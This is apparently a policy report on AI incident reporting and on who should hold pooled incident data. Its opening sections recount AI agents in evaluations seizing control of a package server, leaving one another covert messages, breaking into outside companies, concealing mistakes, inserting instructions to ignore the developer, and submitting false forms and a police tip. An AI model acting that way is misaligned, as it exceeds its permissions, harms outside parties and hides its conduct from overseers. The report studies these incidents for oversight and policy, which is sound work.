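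OpenAI later explained in a technical report that there had been earlier warnings. By late May, agents were using the package server to leave one another messages and reach the internet, and one of OpenAI's teams noticed some of this. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to a security test and advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after the server failed, they found that agents had taken administrator control of it. They took it offline and blocked the known ways in. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

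On 6 July, OpenAI reported the flaw in the package server to its maker, JFrog. Coordinated disclosure is an established way to report software flaws to the people who can fix them, but there was no equivalent for reporting the agents' behaviour, even within OpenAI. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the agents' messages, so they could hardly have warned anyone else.

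Hugging Face discovered and stopped the intrusion itself. On 16 July, it announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. The company had told law enforcement but did not know which model was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

After another alarm on 19 July, OpenAI staff investigated further. The next day, they found Hugging Face login credentials in files that the agents had saved, and they contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server. Each company had part of the evidence, and they connected the two cases within a day of comparing it. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face did, according to The Record's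 *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

The details took longer to come out, and by 24 July industry executives were publicly pressing OpenAI for more (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). Hugging Face soon published a 23-page report. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted it with OpenAI's brief update. OpenAI (2026) did reveal in that update that its agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services. OpenAI published its technical report, which described the earlier alarms, on 26 August, 36 days after its first account of the incident.

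### What Anthropic found when it looked

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began searching the records of its own cybersecurity tests. By the next day, it had found three incidents in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The prompts said the models had no internet access, but an outside company's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. In one case, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems before an automatic check removed it about an hour later.

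Anthropic sent notices to the three organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. It had reached two of them, and neither had noticed the break-in. The earliest incidents dated from April.

The search covered 141,006 test runs and found the problem in six of them, or about 1 in 23,500. At that rate, a developer with 5,000 similar runs would have a 19% chance of seeing it at least once. This estimate is rough at best, because four of the six runs were repeats of one test.

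The search also missed a case. In August, while gathering records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found more tests that had been connected to the internet, including one that contained a break-in from January. Anthropic then searched 481 million records and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. In September, Anthropic reported that it had found no other case as severe as the four it already knew about.

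By then, Anthropic had also changed its explanation. In July, it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because the models seemed to have mistaken real systems for a simulation. After further study, it concluded that the models had discounted considerable evidence that the systems were real and had acted recklessly. A developer that read only the July account might have checked its network settings but not its training methods. A pool would therefore need to send out corrections as well as first reports.

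### More cases, and new deadlines

On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that a Claude model had taken unauthorised actions online during the institute's tests. The testers had deliberately given this model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Later that month, CNN reported that a Meta model had also hacked another company during testing.

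Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside lab was testing it. Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment, according to Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*. They also describe an OpenAI agent that breached a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the government a month after discovering the breach, by writing to a general public inbox. It later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation.

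Anthropic published quickly and had to correct itself, while OpenAI waited for more complete information and left Australia uninformed. Two-stage deadlines, like those in European aviation law, avoid the choice between reporting quickly and reporting fully.

On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed six further incidents (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Models had concealed mistakes, searched for leaked credentials and uploaded files to public websites without permission. In the summaries it kept of its own work, one model had added instructions to ignore the developer's messages. The oldest incident dated from October 2025, about 11 months before the disclosure.

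OpenAI also announced a procedure that lets any employee flag a case. It promises to publish cases within six business days if they are ready for disclosure and within 12 if they need a minor investigation. Complex cases, including many that involve other companies, will take longer. These deadlines will not help if nobody notices an incident for months. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Axios that the company was acting voluntarily because the industry had no shared framework with explicit disclosure standards. By then, OpenAI had been part of the Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement for 18 months.

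Anthropic disclosed more incidents on 9 October. *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (IANS, 2026) reports that models had submitted forms they should not have, exploited basic software flaws and bypassed restrictions on access to some public data. Anthropic considered these incidents less severe than its earlier cases. The new incidents included the visa applications, one submitted in May and the other 19 in August, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026).

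Another model had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. It was making up example tasks and carrying them out on randomly chosen web pages, and its instructions did not forbid submitting forms. The police system marked the tip as spam, so it never reached detectives. The police still called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026).

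### Where the time went

The table gives the dates for five cases, with the time since the previous step in brackets.

| Case | Event | Developer identified it | Developer told those affected | Developer published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July (9 days after it began) | 20 July (same day) | 21 July (1 day) |
| Anthropic, earliest of the first three | April | 24 July (12–16 weeks) | 27 July (3 days) | 30 July (3 days) |
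| Anthropic, fourth break-in | January | August (about 7 months) | Before publication | 9 September |
| Anthropic, August visa forms | August | Late September (3–8 weeks) | 8 October (1–2 weeks) | 9 October (1 day) |
| Anthropic, false police tip | 18 July | 28 September (72 days) | 7 October (9 days) | 9 October (2 days) |

In all five cases, most of the delay came before the developer knew what had happened. The false tip took 83 days to become public, and Anthropic was unaware of it for the first 72. With a 72-hour reporting deadline starting at discovery, the police would have heard by 1 October instead of on 7 October. A 15-day deadline like California's would have allowed Anthropic to wait until 13 October.

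A deadline would have made more difference in the Medicare case, where OpenAI knew about the breach for a month. In the other cases, knowing earlier what to look for would have been more useful. Anthropic learned this from OpenAI's announcement and then needed only a day to find break-ins that had gone unnoticed for up to 16 weeks.

Anthropic may have had earlier signs of its own. In a follow-up letter, US Representative Casar's office asked whether anyone at Anthropic or its testing partner had seen unusual network traffic before 23 July. Anthropic had not answered this question when first asked.

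### How the official channels performed

According to GovAI, California officials said the Hugging Face incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for mandatory reporting. Fischer and Presta write that none of the year's break-ins clearly met it, and that the New York and Illinois laws use essentially the same definition. Those laws' shorter deadlines would therefore have made no difference.

OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in. Fischer and Presta say it is unclear whether OpenAI had to, because the AI Act's list of serious incidents arguably leaves out such break-ins. The European Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches but is not binding. The AI Office judged OpenAI's report insufficient and began looking into the case. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. But EU rules did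 not require anyone to pass the lessons on to other developers.

Two US representatives introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July and cited the Hugging Face incident as an example of the danger. But according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would require reports only of events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", so it would not have covered that incident. This may be because the bill was drafted before OpenAI or Hugging Face had said anything publicly; the draft is dated 13 July.

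After Anthropic's October disclosures, the White House task force said that notification was "not optional". Curi and colleagues point out, however, that the task force did not say what would happen to a company that failed to report.

The Frontier Model Forum's agreement was the best channel for warning other developers, since all four companies whose models broke into outside systems belong to it. Its members may have shared more information than outsiders know. But Anthropic says it began its search in response to OpenAI's public disclosure, which suggests that no earlier private warning had prompted it to look.

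### GovAI's recommendations

GovAI concludes that current rules do not reliably ensure that developers report such incidents, that independent investigators examine them or that the rest of the industry learns from them. It makes seven recommendations to policymakers:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
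3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Make it easier to tell whose agent was responsible.
5. Specify which data developers must keep.
6. Try out safe harbours to encourage candid, early reports.
7. Require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they do so, and make sure the lessons reach the rest of the industry.

The first two recommendations could have covered OpenAI's alarms in June and early July, when there was still time to prevent the attack on Hugging Face. Better attribution might have saved several days after the attack, since Hugging Face could have contacted OpenAI directly. The year's events also support the fifth recommendation, because Anthropic was able to find the January break-in when it looked in August only because it had kept the records.

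Independent investigations did take place, but by agreement with the developers. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined the behaviour of OpenAI's models. Anthropic's agreement gives METR an initial eight weeks, access to a wide range of records and permission to hear confidential information from staff. GovAI says the voluntary investigations produced concrete lessons but left important questions open because their scope was limited.

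Mandatory reporting of near misses is harder to judge. The Forum's objection that too many reports would bury the serious ones is plausible. If one in a thousand of the 9.2 million records that Claude reviewed had described a near miss, Anthropic alone would have had 9,200 to report. A rule would need a narrower trigger, such as an agent gaining administrator control or reaching the internet from a closed test. Only the seventh recommendation would directly ensure that other developers hear about such incidents.

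### Did voluntary disclosure work?

There is a reasonable case that voluntary publication worked. OpenAI published its first account a day after it linked its models to the attack. Within nine days, Anthropic had searched its records, notified two of the victims and published its findings, and it encouraged other developers to do the same. No law required any of this. Public posts also reach companies outside the Forum, whereas a confidential report to a state office might have helped only that office.

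But the warning could have come earlier. OpenAI's staff knew by 5 July that agents had taken control of an internal server. If OpenAI had warned other developers on 6 July, when it wrote to JFrog, and Anthropic had reacted as quickly as it later did, Anthropic would have found its first three incidents about two weeks sooner. A warning in late May could have led Anthropic to find them eight weeks sooner and might have prevented a break-in by one of its research models in June. This assumes that OpenAI would have recognised what it was seeing, which its own account makes doubtful.

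Developers also followed the example unevenly. Google did not disclose its own case until a newspaper contacted it, and nobody can tell how many developers never searched or searched and said nothing. Anthropic's first search covered only cybersecurity tests, so it could not have found the false police tip, which a model had sent five days before the search began.

The response to Anthropic's October disclosures may make other companies less willing to search their own records for incidents. Anthropic searched its records, found incidents that the authorities had missed and reported them. The police then criticized the company, and the White House warned it that "delayed notification" would not be tolerated. A developer that had never searched would have had nothing to report and would have avoided both the criticism and the warning.

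## Who should hold the pooled data?

A developer deciding whether to search its own records for incidents will care who receives the results and what the recipient can do with them.

Wei and Heim describe reporting systems along seven dimensions. The table applies these dimensions to NASA's aviation system, California's SB 53 and the draft SAFE exchange.

| Dimension | NASA's ASRS | California SB 53 | SAFE draft |
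|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning | Mainly accountability | Learning |
| Who reports, and to whom | Aviation workers, to NASA | Large developers, to the state | Members, to the exchange |
| Type of incident | Safety | Safety and some security | Mainly security |
| How far the danger went | Hazards and near misses | Mostly death, injury or catastrophe | Incidents and some near misses |
| Enforcement | Voluntary | Required by law | Binding on those who join |
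| Reporter's identity | NASA knows it, then removes it | The state knows it | The exchange knows it |
| What follows | Alerts, public database | Annual summary | Shared tests and controls |

Who holds the data tends to vary with whether reporting is mandatory and what the reports are for. In most of the nine US industries that Wei and Heim studied, which include nuclear power, dams, pesticides and healthcare, regulators run the mandatory reporting systems, while agencies without enforcement powers run those meant for learning. Regulators may avoid asking for reports that would make them look bad, which fits the account of managers discouraging reports at the control tower in Washington.

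But a regulator can compel companies to report. Wei and Heim cite research by Kesari, who found that complaints of identity theft fell by about 10% where companies had to report data breaches to state attorneys general. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there did not report thefts even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. A custodian that relied on voluntary reports would probably not have heard of those thefts either.

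An independent custodian also does not guarantee that companies will join. NASA runs a confidential reporting system for US railways, modelled on the aviation one, but only 23 of 800 railway companies took part, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Since NASA runs both systems, something else must explain why aviation did better. Wei and Heim point to the limits on the FAA's use of reports in enforcement and to the industry's early role in designing the system. They doubt that AI developers would join as readily as airlines did, because competition discourages sharing and the AI industry has almost no unions to help run programmes for staff.

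Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025), in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, argue that AI needs a reporting system like the one for drug side effects. They drew on 21 studies of US reporting systems and compared 11 systems in detail. Voluntary systems missed many events even when the law protected reporters, and broad criteria brought in too many weak reports. They therefore recommend requiring developers to report only a narrow set of severe events at first, while letting anyone report less severe ones voluntarily.

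All 11 systems give the public at least some access to their data, which lets outsiders check the custodian's conclusions. In one partnership, academic researchers identified serious drug reactions faster than the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did alone.

Gailmard and colleagues compare 11 systems, and a government agency helps run all of them except the AI Incident Database. However, they define such systems as ones that governments run or help to run, so their comparison can't show whether a private custodian would do better. It also leaves out ASIAS, the airlines' data pool, which a private non-profit analyses and the public cannot search.

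They would send each report to the agency that knows the field, so a failure of medical AI would go through the FDA's existing channels. This would avoid building a new system for every industry, but no agency is an obvious place to report a coding agent that deletes a customer's credentials. A single intake desk could spare developers having to work out where to report. Wei and Heim describe one run by the US Coast Guard, which takes reports of pollution, rail accidents and suspicious activity at sea and passes each to the right agency. In cybersecurity, by contrast, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which overlap.

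### Seven kinds of custodian

| Custodian | What it can see | Whom it answers to | Why a developer might trust it | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator (FAA, EU AI Office) | What the law requires companies to report | Government and courts | Rivals must report too | It can punish the reporter |
| Public body without enforcement power (NASA) | What people volunteer, plus follow-up calls | Government | It can't punish and sells nothing | It can't make anyone join or fix a problem |
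| Contracted non-profit (MITRE) | Members' routine data as well as reports | The agency that hires it and a joint board | It doesn't compete with members | It depends on a government contract |
| Foundation serving an international programme (Uppsala) | Reports that national centres pass on | Its board, with seats for WHO | It serves many countries | It is far from the original evidence |
| Industry association (Frontier Model Forum) | What members choose to share | Its members | Members write the rules | Larger members may dominate |
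| Government AI institute (UK AI Security Institute) | Its own tests and what developers give it | One government | It has technical staff | Foreign developers may distrust its government |
| International organisation (OECD, IAEA) | What states report or the press publishes | Member states | No single state controls it | Members may be slow to agree |

Of the custodians that rivals have accepted voluntarily, MITRE sees the most, because it receives data from ordinary flights as well as those with problems. The advantage of a government AI institute is that it can find misbehaviour without waiting for a developer to report it, as the UK institute did in August.

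The IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, generally requires a country to have its own incident reporting system before it can join the international one. According to Wei and Heim, this arrangement lets national bodies filter out reports that would not help anyone abroad. An AI pool with the same rule would have to wait for national systems, most of which do not exist yet. A pool could start sooner if it took reports directly from the few companies that train the most advanced models.

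A contracted non-profit seems best placed to hold reports of failures that developers find themselves, provided that developers and public bodies share control of its board. A regulator could separately receive reports of severe harm. But records of AI agents at work may contain customers' code, private messages and details of how a developer trains its models. Companies might refuse to send these records to any custodian, even an independent one.

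### Leaving the records where they are

Health insurers raised a similar objection when the FDA wanted to study the safety of medicines in their records. Optum, a participating health data company, recalls "a lot of resistance to sharing data". The FDA responded with Sentinel, a distributed network in which each company keeps its own records and sends back only results. The Sentinel Initiative lists competing insurers, including Aetna and Humana, among its participants.

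Each participant converts its records to a common format. An operations centre, led by the Harvard Pilgrim Health Care Institute, writes one program and sends it to the participants. They run it on their own computers and return results without patients' identities, according to the FDA. For example, 15 organisations ran the same analysis for *Use of Antidiabetic drugs during pregnancy among U.S. women with Livebirth deliveries* and returned only summaries.

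Health plans and providers currently supply Sentinel with new data on about 138.7 million people. The Sentinel Initiative's *What's Happening with Sentinel* reports that more than 120 of its drug studies have contributed to FDA "regulatory actions or discussion" since 2016. That is a fairly low bar, because a study counts even if it contributed only to discussion. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) runs a similar network, DARWIN EU, with 40 data partners in 18 European countries. It covers more than 280 million patients, according to EMA (2026).

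Suppose six AI developers set up such a network and the custodian wants to know how often coding agents delete files that the user did not ask them to touch. One query might go as follows:

1. The custodian and the developers define the event. The agent must issue a command to delete a file that existed before the run and that the request did not cover.
2. Each developer converts its logs to a common format, with fields for the model, the product around it, the agent's permissions, the command and whether a safeguard blocked it.
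3. The custodian tests its program on invented logs with known deletions, then sends it to all six developers.
4. Each developer runs the program on the same month of logs. It returns the number of runs searched and the number flagged, for each model and product.
5. The custodian compares the rates and investigates any that look odd.

The results, with invented numbers and one product per developer, might look like this:

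| Developer | Runs searched | Runs flagged | Flagged per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4,000,000 | 120 | 3.0 |
| B | 2,500,000 | 70 | 2.8 |
| C | 1,000,000 | 31 | 3.1 |
| D | 1,000,000 | 290 | 29.0 |
| E | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 |
| F | 500,000 | 14 | 2.8 |
| All six | 10,000,000 | 525 | 5.3 |

The query supplies the denominator that VigiBase lacks, and no customer's files leave the developer. But the combined rate of 5.3 doesn't describe any of the six, and the numbers alone aren't enough to explain D or E.

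D's agent may really be ten times as destructive, or D's logs may not record which files the agent created, so that the program counts routine cleanup as a failure. If a reviewer read 50 of D's flagged runs and found 45 harmless, the estimated rate would fall to about 2.9, close to most of the others.

If E's agent behaved like most of the others, E would have about 30 flagged runs, so luck can't plausibly explain why it has none. Its agent may be safer, or it may overwrite files with blank ones instead of deleting them, which the program does not detect. Reading runs at random would hardly help. If 30 failures were hidden among a million runs, a reviewer who read 1,000 runs would have only a 3% chance of finding one. Searching for users who asked how to recover a lost file would work better.

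An AI network would therefore need a rule that lets outside reviewers read some full records, perhaps at the developer's offices. Sentinel has similar exceptions. Its participants can provide text records when a study needs them, according to *Common data models and data standards for tabular health data*. *Developing a PRogram to Educate and Sensitize Caregivers* describes a trial in which two insurers agreed to share individual patients' records with identifying details removed.

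Even with that rule, people can use a network to answer only the questions they think to ask. For example, probably nobody would have written a query for messages between agents on a package server before OpenAI's agents began leaving them there. The FDA uses Sentinel alongside its other monitoring, including side-effect reports from doctors and patients. An AI pool would likewise need written reports to identify suspected new problems and a network to measure how common each one is.

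Some questions also cannot be answered with the available data. EMA found that close to 80% of the research questions it assessed in the year to February 2026 were feasible using data from DARWIN EU and its separate research contracts. *Distributed Regression Analysis Application in Large Distributed Data Networks* warns that human error, mismatched software versions and firewalls can stop an analysis or bias its results. Sentinel's operations centre routinely checks the data that participants have converted, according to *A Query Workflow Design to Perform Automatable Distributed Regression Analysis*.

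Such checks would matter more for AI. An insurer in Sentinel mostly holds records about drugs that other companies make, so it has little reason to hide a side effect. An AI developer would run the query on its own product and could convert its logs in a way that made the product look better. Six companies have agreed under the White House Accord to hire outside auditors, who could check the conversion if their contracts allowed it.

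### The dispute over SAFE

SAFE proposes an exchange with no public custodian, governed independently by people from across the AI industry and beyond, so that no vendor or part of the industry controls the findings. According to the Linux Foundation, the same process would apply to open and proprietary models.

This approach is fast. The alliance published its draft one week after it formed, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback". But OpenAI and Anthropic had not joined the alliance, which weakens this as evidence of neutrality.

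In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former UN official, objects that SAFE has no equivalent of NASA. Governments could only observe, and the draft mentions no international public institution. Accascina once reported to NASA about straying into restricted airspace after another transmission drowned out part of a controller's instruction. NASA seemed a safe place to admit this, partly because it had no commercial interest in the outcome.

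Accascina fears that companies will settle what counts as an AI incident before anyone else has a say, and cites ICANN, which coordinates internet names and addresses, as a precedent. ICANN grew out of a US government paper in 1998 and, in Accascina's view, lacked international legitimacy until the US gave up its special role in 2016. Accascina therefore proposes that SAFE involve institutions such as the OECD and the UN from the start in defining categories and spreading lessons. They would have no veto and would not see confidential reports. The company whose system failed could correct errors, but it would not be the only judge of whether publication is safe.

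These requests are modest enough for SAFE to accept, but they don't answer the original objection. Letting the OECD comment on categories would still leave no public institution holding the data. The airlines' pool suggests that the custodian doesn't have to be public, since MITRE is a private company. But MITRE doesn't run an airline, and government representatives help decide what it may analyse. SAFE could copy this by hiring an outside analyst and giving public bodies votes on definitions and publication. Some companies might then share less, for fear that officials would use the reports against them.

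In a comment on the article, Justin Philip Flores pointed out that air traffic controllers can see an aircraft stray off course even if the pilot says nothing, but a body that relies on AI companies to volunteer evidence has no such independent view. Flores asked what SAFE could offer instead. Accascina replied that a common record would be better than none, which is true but doesn't solve the problem.

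### Failures that developers cannot see

Even an honest developer can't report what happens on other people's computers. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately, and the developer receives no logs. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) therefore argues that reporting should cover everyone who supplies or deploys a model. It cites a June 2026 experiment in which University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running locally could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. If criminals released such a worm, the query in the earlier example would find nothing, because the developers would have no records to search.

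Organizations other than the developer might notice signs of an incident. Flores cites ROME, an experimental Alibaba agent whose escape was first detected by a cloud firewall. The team treated it as an ordinary security incident until they compared the firewall's timestamps with the agent's training records. Including cloud companies in the pool would improve the chances of connecting such records.

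Wei and Heim find a precedent in the reporting of harm from pesticides, which also cause harm far from the company that made them. In the US, these reports come from farm workers, doctors, laboratories, poison control centres and others. Extra sources help even when one system dominates. In a study of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft, most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added information to another 7%.

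Users tend to report problems to the seller and rarely to the authorities. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product told the retailer or service provider, 26% the manufacturer and 10% a government agency. If only model developers contributed to the pool, it would therefore miss many complaints about coding agents that other companies sell, unless those companies passed them on.

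Independent researchers often tell only one developer about a flaw that affects several, or tell nobody because they lack legal protection, according to Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025). The paper proposes a central organisation to sort such reports and send them to every company concerned, much as CERT/CC does for software. Dixon and Frase's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024) calls for mandatory reporting, voluntary reporting and a channel for the public, with an independent agency to investigate serious cases.

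SAFE would do better than the Frontier Model Forum here, since its draft invites cloud providers and independent researchers to take part. Makers of open-weight models would also have allies among the drafters, such as Red Hat, which signed a letter supporting such models. Ordinary users have no obvious representative, and Axios names no consumer groups among the participants.

Wider membership would bring in more reports about open-weight models, but it would not show how common the failures are. A site such as Hugging Face can count how often people download a model, but not how often they run their copies.

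## How can reports stay confidential while their lessons spread?

A custodian has to warn other developers about a failure without exposing the company that reported it. Confidentiality rules can protect four things, each from a different risk.

| What needs protection | Danger | Example of a rule |
|---|---|---|
| The person who reports | Dismissal or punishment | NASA returns the reporter's name and keeps no copy |
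| The company concerned | Lawsuits, bad press, lost customers | NASA removes company names |
| Trade secrets | Rivals copy a method | Members of the Frontier Model Forum may use what they receive only for safety and security |
| Instructions for causing the harm | Attackers repeat it | CERT/CC keeps software flaws under embargo |

A single rule rarely covers everything in the table. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, protects people but not organisations, according to EMA's *Considerations on the international transfer of personal (health) data in ICSRs/SUSARs* (2026). So a developer couldn't use it to keep its own name out of a report. Drug monitoring hides patients' identities but names the medicine, which often reveals the manufacturer. NASA's aviation system hides the identities of both the pilot and the airline. One likely reason for the difference is that the law requires drug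 companies to report, whereas NASA relies on voluntary reports.

### What NASA destroys and what it publishes

NASA stamps the date on the slip with the reporter's name and returns it as proof of the report, keeping no copy, according to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021). Analysts delete company names and any remaining details that could identify the people involved (NASA, 2017).

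The FAA has promised not to ask for the reports, and it says there has been no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management. The promise doesn't cover reports of accidents and crimes that NASA forwards to other agencies with the names still included.

In 2018, only about 7% of reports reached the public database, according to AOPA, a US pilots' association. But people have searched it more than 420,000 times since 2006, and NASA's monthly newsletter of lessons gets over 1.5 million reads a year, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). Both are open to everyone, so pilots can learn from them without working for a participating airline.

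An AI pool probably shouldn't copy this system exactly. Between July and September, Anthropic changed its explanation of its models' break-ins, and a custodian that had destroyed the link to the first report could not have attached the correction. The custodian could instead give each reporter a random case number to quote when sending more information, though its analysts still couldn't call the reporter if a similar case arrived months later.

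### Who may see what

Under European aviation law, a report is "disidentified" once it contains no personal data, such as names and addresses. To anonymise it, officials must also remove the organisation's name and any detail from which a reader could infer who was involved. Regulators across the EU can see disidentified reports, so they may know which airline had the problem.

An airline or manufacturer that wants information from the European repository must apply for it. It can get details about its own equipment, operations or field of activity. For anything else, it gets only anonymised or combined information unless it gives a detailed written justification. It must use what it receives for the stated purpose and can't pass it on without the provider's written consent.

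The European Union also forbids authorities and companies to use the reports to assign blame or liability, or for any purpose other than safety. Britain kept these limits when it left. A European Commission review found that people filed more reports under the regulation, but that its "just culture" rules, which are meant to spare staff from punishment for honest mistakes, were difficult to apply. Each member state must publish an annual review with anonymised totals, trends and the action it has taken, so the public can at least check whether officials responded.

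VigiBase, the international database of drug side effects, has several levels of access:

| Who | What they can see | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Totals by substance, continent and age group | None for a basic search |
| Licence holders, such as drug companies and researchers | Individual cases, with region and age group instead of country and age | Vetting, an annual fee and limits on use |
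| National centres | VigiBase, through the Uppsala centre's search tools | Membership of the WHO programme |

Licence holders do not receive written accounts of cases, medical histories or laboratory results, according to Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *VigiBase Extract Case Level*. They may not use the data to identify patients or profile doctors. Anyone who publishes findings must explain that some reports are more likely than others to reflect a real effect of the drug. A user who leaves this out may lose access, according to Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *Caveat Document* (2018).

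Such conditions are hard to enforce once someone has a copy. EudraVigilance, the EU's database, lets manufacturers read fuller accounts of cases involving their own medicines. In 2022, EMA learned that some manufacturers had sent these accounts to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) without removing personal data. Restricted accounts then appeared on a public US website, according to EMA's *International transfer of personal (health) data in ICSRs originating from EudraVigilance* (2022).

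Trade secrets can limit sharing even between public bodies. A 2015 arrangement lets EU officials and WHO exchange confidential information about medicines among staff who need to know it. But they remain bound by commercial secrecy and sometimes need permission from the company that supplied the information (BioPharma-Reporter, *EC, EU and WHO share 'need to know' private drug data*, 2015).

Cybersecurity teams use a simpler method. The colour labels that they attach to shared information follow the Traffic Light Protocol, which FIRST (2022) standardised:

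- Red: only the people taking part in the exchange may see it.
- Amber: recipients may share it within their organisation and with its clients, if they need to know.
- Green: recipients may share it within their professional community but not publicly.
- Clear: anyone may share it.

A developer that finds its agents leaving each other messages on a package server could discuss its logs with engineers from two other companies under a red label, send a description to security teams under amber, and publish a test for the problem under clear. The labels take little effort to use and are easy to understand, but the sender chooses them, so a company could mark an embarrassing finding red and leave it that way for years. An AI pool would therefore need labels that expire unless the custodian agrees to extend them.

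Kolt and colleagues adapted tiered disclosure to AI in 2024, before the current laws and sharing agreements existed. They proposed that developers tell only government about their training methods and planned models, but share information about risks, harms and safeguards with government, other developers and independent experts. An incident report would describe the dangerous behaviour but not the model's design or training data. Government would learn which company had reported the incident, and the other recipients could receive an anonymous version.

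Kolt and colleagues acknowledged that some information doesn't fit neatly into either tier. For example, a new technique for making a model follow its instructions is a safeguard, but it may also make the product better. They also warned that recipients might use the tests described in an anonymous report to work out who had sent it.

### Why six companies cannot hide in a crowd

Suppose a report from one of six developers reveals two facts about the company, and three of the six fit each of them. For example, the model may have been released that month, and an outside firm may have tested it. If the two facts are unrelated, the number of companies that fit both is as follows:

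| Companies that fit both | Chance of this outcome | An outsider's chance of guessing correctly |
|---|---|---|
| One | 30% | 100% |
| Two | 60% | 50% |
| Three | 10% | 33% |

Overall, an outsider would guess correctly about 63% of the time, compared with 17% without the two facts. A rival would be right more often because it can rule itself out. If only two companies fit, the one that didn't send the report knows the other did.

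A pilot is much harder to identify. If 100,000 people could have filed a report, two facts that each rule out half of the remaining candidates still leave 25,000. It would take about 17 such facts to identify one person.

News reports provide further clues about which incident an anonymous report describes. After Hugging Face announced in July that an AI agent had attacked it, any anonymous report of an agent breaking into a site that hosts AI models would have pointed to that attack. Engineers may also recognise a rival's model from the way it writes.

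The custodian can remove such details, but engineers often need them. In Qu and colleagues' tests, the product around the model made a large difference, so a report that omits the product to protect its maker may also omit the cause.

### What each remedy costs

Delaying a report makes it harder to link to a recent release or news story. But a report that arrives six months late may describe a model the developer has already replaced. The custodian could partly avoid this problem by sending members a test for the fault immediately and holding back the account of how someone found it.

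Publishing only combined figures protects companies less than it seems to. In the earlier invented example of agents deleting files, developer D had 290 flagged runs and the other five had 235 in total. If D joined the pool a month after the others, anyone could estimate its count by subtracting the old total from the new one. Combined figures are also less useful to engineers, because an average can mislead, as in that example.

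The custodian could also merge several cases into one lesson and publish it only after three developers had reported the fault. Readers would then know that at least three of the six had it, but not which ones. In the first example of a pool of six, this rule would lower the chance of a warning from 58% to 44%, because the three sightings would have to come from different developers. The custodian would also never publish a warning about a fault that only one model had.

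With secure computation, developers can add up their failure counts without revealing them to anyone, including the custodian. Suppose developers A, B and C have seen 4, 0 and 2 failures. Each splits its count into three random numbers that add up to the count, keeps one and sends one to each of the other two developers.

| | Held by A | Held by B | Held by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A splits 4 | 9 | −7 | 2 |
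| B splits 0 | −3 | 8 | −5 |
| C splits 2 | 1 | 6 | −5 |
| Sum | 7 | 7 | −8 |

Each developer announces only the sum of the numbers it holds. The three sums add up to 6, the correct total, but A can't tell how the other two failures were divided between B and C. Real systems use much larger random numbers.

This method hides what each developer enters, but someone could still learn a company's count by comparing totals before and after it joined. It also prevents a reviewer from checking a suspicious count by reading the runs behind it. It's little help with a written account of a failure nobody has seen before.

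A custodian with a duty of secrecy can keep the most useful detail. Its analysts know who sent each report, so they can ask questions and write a warning that leaves out whatever would identify the company. This is probably the best option for a pool of six developers, and the airlines accept a similar arrangement with MITRE. But a single leak could expose every member, and outsiders would struggle to notice if the analysts missed something, as the airlines' analysts did near Washington.

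### What users have written

Records of AI failures can also expose people who never chose to report anything. A user's request may contain a colleague's name, a medical question or an employer's code. The GDPR covers any information about a person who can be identified, even indirectly, so deleting the name may not be enough. It applies to developers outside the EU if they offer services to people there.

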